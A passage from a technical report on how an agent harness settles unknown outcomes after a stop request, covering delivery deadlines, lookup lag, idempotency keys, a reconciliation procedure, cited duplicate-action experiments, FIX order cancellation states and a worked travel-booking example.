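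A harness that waits before checking an action's outcome has to allow for both a late request and a lagging lookup. Suppose the hotel records the booking *δ* seconds after the harness sends the request, and its lookup may be up to *λ* seconds behind its records. Until *δ* + *λ* seconds after sending, every query can return "not found", just as if the network had lost the request.

So a program that gives up *T* seconds after sending and reports that there is no booking can be wrong if *δ* + *λ* is greater than *T*. If *δ* has no limit, no *T* is safe. Li uses this argument to prove that an agent can't avoid duplicates just by checking before it retries.

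If the hotel guarantees that it will finish or drop every request within *Δ* seconds of sending, a "not found" is final when the harness asks at least

*Δ* + *λ*

seconds after sending. The hotel's limits of 1 second for delivery and 300 for processing make *Δ* 301. With a lookup that is up to 20 seconds behind, the harness has to ask 321 seconds after sending, or at 330.6 seconds in the example.

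Li tested this kind of waiting. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got exactly one effect in 99 per cent of runs, but one that waited 60 seconds did so in only 43 per cent. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour got exactly one effect in only 84 per cent of runs. With keys attached by the harness, 94 per cent of runs had exactly one effect, and those runs took 1.5 minutes on average.

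The models were poor at choosing how long to wait. In 123 runs, an agent waited at least a minute and then repeated a request that was still on its way, and every one of these runs ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had allowed for the lag in the lookup, but not for the request itself arriving late.

A fence can replace the deadline, because a hotel that refuses everything sent under the stopped run will refuse the late booking too. For a single request, a simpler service would be enough. The hotel could accept a cancellation for a key it has not seen yet, record the cancellation, and refuse the booking with that key if it arrives.

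### The reconciliation procedure

Once no new effects can begin, the list of actions can't grow, and a fixed program can settle it as follows:

1. List every logged action without a final outcome, including those in the subagents' logs.
2. Ask each service about the action by its key. Record "done" if the answer matches the logged request, and "refused" if the service rejected it. If the service is still working on it, ask again later.
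3. If the answer is "not found", record "refused" only when a deadline or a fence rules out a late effect. Until then, keep the outcome as "unknown" and schedule another query.
4. Repeat a request only if the user still wants its effect and a repeat is safe.
5. For each action that is done, either accept it or compensate for it. Log the compensation as a new action with its own key, and settle it in the same way.
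6. When the time limit runs out, pass everything still unknown to a person, with the request, the key, the last answer, the money at stake and any deadline.

The first step must not rely on entries being marked "unknown". In *KedgeFlow*, a crash can leave an action reserved but unmarked, and the reconciliation function then misses it.

For the fourth step, Liu and colleagues give an exact rule for when a repeat is safe. Let *W* be the set of all situations that fit the evidence. A repeat is justified if

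the original key still protects it, or for every *w* in *W*, the original request has ended without an effect.

The key protects a repeated request only if the service still has the key and the request's details are the same. Some requests are safe to repeat even without a key. One of Xu's test actions moved a case from one state to another, and the database accepted it only if the case was still in the original state. When the simpler versions of the system sent this request again after a fault, the second attempt always failed because the first attempt had already moved the case.

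*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a program that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. The check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and the program repeats the action only on "false". With frequent faults, this reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent in one task and from 76 to 20 per cent in another, with 25 runs per version. An out-of-date lookup can still cause a duplicate, because the program acts on "false" at once. In a separate test, a version that checked but never repeated had slightly fewer duplicates (20 per cent) than one that did both (28 per cent). Not repeating is therefore a sensible default for a stopped agent.

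Besides settling the unanswered requests, the program should compare its "done" entries with each service's own list and look for effects that the log doesn't mention. When the network delivered a request twice in Li's tests, the strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74 per cent of runs, although each log would have shown one successful call. For the trip, the program could check the traveller's card statement for a second hotel charge, or for a charge by a subagent that nobody had recorded.

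### When the procedure finishes

The procedure is certain to settle every outcome if all of these hold:

- Every service can look up a request by its key, and answers correctly within *r* seconds.
- Every service has a firm limit *Δ* on late effects and *λ* on the lag of its lookup.
- The log lists every request.

The program then has the outcome of a request sent at time *t* by *t* + *Δ* + *λ* + *r* at the latest. For the hotel, with *r* at 1 second, this is 331.6 seconds. If the program then immediately sends a cancellation, and the same limits apply, it has the outcome of the cancellation by 653.6 seconds, or about eleven minutes. The process ends there because compensating actions have no compensating actions of their own. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, the case goes to a person.

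Some services offer no way to check whether an action took effect. One of Li's simulated services, for example, was a social network without a list of posts. The strongest models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of the affected runs and caused duplicates in only 13 per cent. They caused duplicates in about 30 per cent of runs where the service had a lookup but no protection against repeats, because they trusted lookups that couldn't yet show the delayed action. Li's operator always knew what had happened, but a hotel receptionist might not.

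An expired idempotency key causes a similar problem. If the harness runs on a laptop that stays closed for two days, Stripe may have deleted the key by the time the laptop is opened. The harness can still search by amount and date, but it may find a different payment. It must not resend the old request to check, because Stripe would treat it as a new payment if the key has been deleted.

If the service sets no limit on how late an action can take effect, "not found" never becomes final. The person who takes over may still decide that after a week the risk is small enough to ignore. The report should record that as a decision and keep the outcome as "unknown".

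A service can also give wrong answers, such as reporting a booking as cancelled when it has only registered the request. The program can't detect the error if the service keeps giving the same answer. A bank statement or a phone call might reveal it, so the report should name the source of each outcome.

The program always finishes, because its last step passes any remaining actions to a person when time runs out. It can't guarantee that no actions will remain.

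### How stock exchanges handle a late cancellation

Electronic trading has the same problem, because someone may accept an order while the cancellation is on its way. Many brokers and exchanges communicate through the FIX protocol, which defines precise states for this situation. A firm gives each order a unique number, and a cancel request includes both its own number and the order's.

When the broker or exchange acknowledges a cancel request, the order's state becomes "Pending Cancel". FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* warns in capital letters that this doesn't mean the order has been cancelled. The document works through two cases that both begin with an order for 10,000 shares.

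| Event | Shares traded if the cancellation succeeds | Shares traded if it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sends the cancel request | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A trade report crosses the request on the connection | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| More shares trade while the order is "Pending Cancel" | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Final state | "Canceled" | "Filled" |

In the first case, the order's status is "Canceled" although 6,000 shares have been traded. The word alone would mislead the firm, so each report also gives the number of shares traded and the number still open. A stop report needs the same kind of detail when an agent has completed only part of an action, such as emailing 60 of 100 customers.

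In the second case, the exchange rejects the cancellation and gives a reason. *Cancel Reject Message Fields*, from the manual of the US exchange operator Cboe, lists three reasons: too late to cancel, unknown order, and already pending.

A broker's reply of "unknown order", like the hotel's "not found", isn't final. FIX Trading Community notes that rejecting a cancellation for an unknown order doesn't use up the order's number, so the broker could presumably still accept the order if it arrived later. In another case it describes, an electronic order fails to arrive and the firm passes it on verbally instead. When the original arrives, the broker has to recognise it as a duplicate and reject it.

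FIX also distinguishes asking about an order from resending it. A status request returns the state of an order and can't create one. A firm can instead resend the order, marked as a possible repeat. If the broker already has an order with that number, it returns the order's current state. Otherwise, it treats the message as a new order. A firm that no longer wants the shares should therefore send a status request.

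An order's status can change even after a broker reports it as "Filled", meaning fully traded. In one case, the broker later withdraws a trade of 1,000 shares and corrects the price of another from 110 to 100. Trading firms therefore keep comparing their own records with the exchange's after an order looks finished.

An exchange decides on both trades and cancellations, so its final answer settles whether an order can still trade and how much has traded. The protocol also provides a definite reply to every cancellation request. An agent's harness, by contrast, has to combine replies from several companies, some of which may never reply.

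### Settling the trip

Suppose the traveller presses Stop at noon, which is 10.0 seconds on the example's clock. The hotel and the rental company accept keys, their lookups show their current records, and both finish or drop every request within 301 seconds of sending. There is no gate or fence.

At 10.0 seconds the harness's log shows a confirmed flight hold, an email accepted by the mail server and an unanswered hotel request. It also shows that the harness asked the subagent to find a car, but not whether the subagent has requested one, so the report has to mark the car as unknown even though the subagent has sent nothing yet.

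The subagent's acknowledgement and log arrive at 10.6 seconds. The log lists the car request and its key. No new effects can begin after this. At 10.7, the harness queries both companies about their requests. The hotel replies "not found" at 10.9, and the rental company has not replied by 11.

The hotel's computer records the booking at 12 seconds. At 15 seconds the rental company replies that it has no cars left and has rejected the request. The harness queries the hotel again at 40 seconds and receives a booking number at 40.3 seconds. The traveller reads the report, decides against the trip and asks the harness to undo what it can.

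| | 10.0 s | 11 s | 40.3 s | After the traveller cancels the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Stop requested | No new effects can begin | Every outcome known | Every outcome known |
| Stop confirmed by | Harness | Harness, subagent | Harness, subagent | Harness, subagent |
| Flight hold | Done | Done | Done | Done and compensated |
| Hotel booking | Unknown, no reply | Unknown, could still appear until 310.6 s | Done | Done and compensated |
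| Confirmation email | Done | Done | Done | Done, correction sent |
| Car rental | Unknown, subagent not confirmed | Unknown, sent at 10.2 s | Refused | Refused |
| Cost of backing out | 0 or 40 euros, plus any car fee | 0 or 40 euros, plus any car fee | 40 euros | 40 euros, paid |

If the program had treated the hotel's first answer as final, it would have reported at 11 seconds that there was no room. The traveller would have learned from a bill about the 40 euros, or the full 200 after midnight.

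If the network had lost the hotel request instead, every query would have returned "not found". The report would have changed to "refused" after a query at 310.6 seconds, about five minutes after the traveller pressed Stop. Backing out would have cost nothing.

Those five minutes would matter more if the traveller pressed Stop at four minutes to midnight. The booking might then appear only after the cancellation fee had risen to 200 euros, and no earlier query to the hotel could rule that out. If the hotel accepted cancellations for keys it had not seen yet, the harness could avoid this risk by sending one immediately.

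The last column depends on new actions, which the harness has to log and settle like the others. If the hotel didn't answer the cancellation request, the booking would be "done" but its compensation "unknown", and the harness would have until midnight to find out. If the traveller decides to keep the flight and the room instead, the report at 40.3 seconds is final, the email needs no correction, and only the car is missing.
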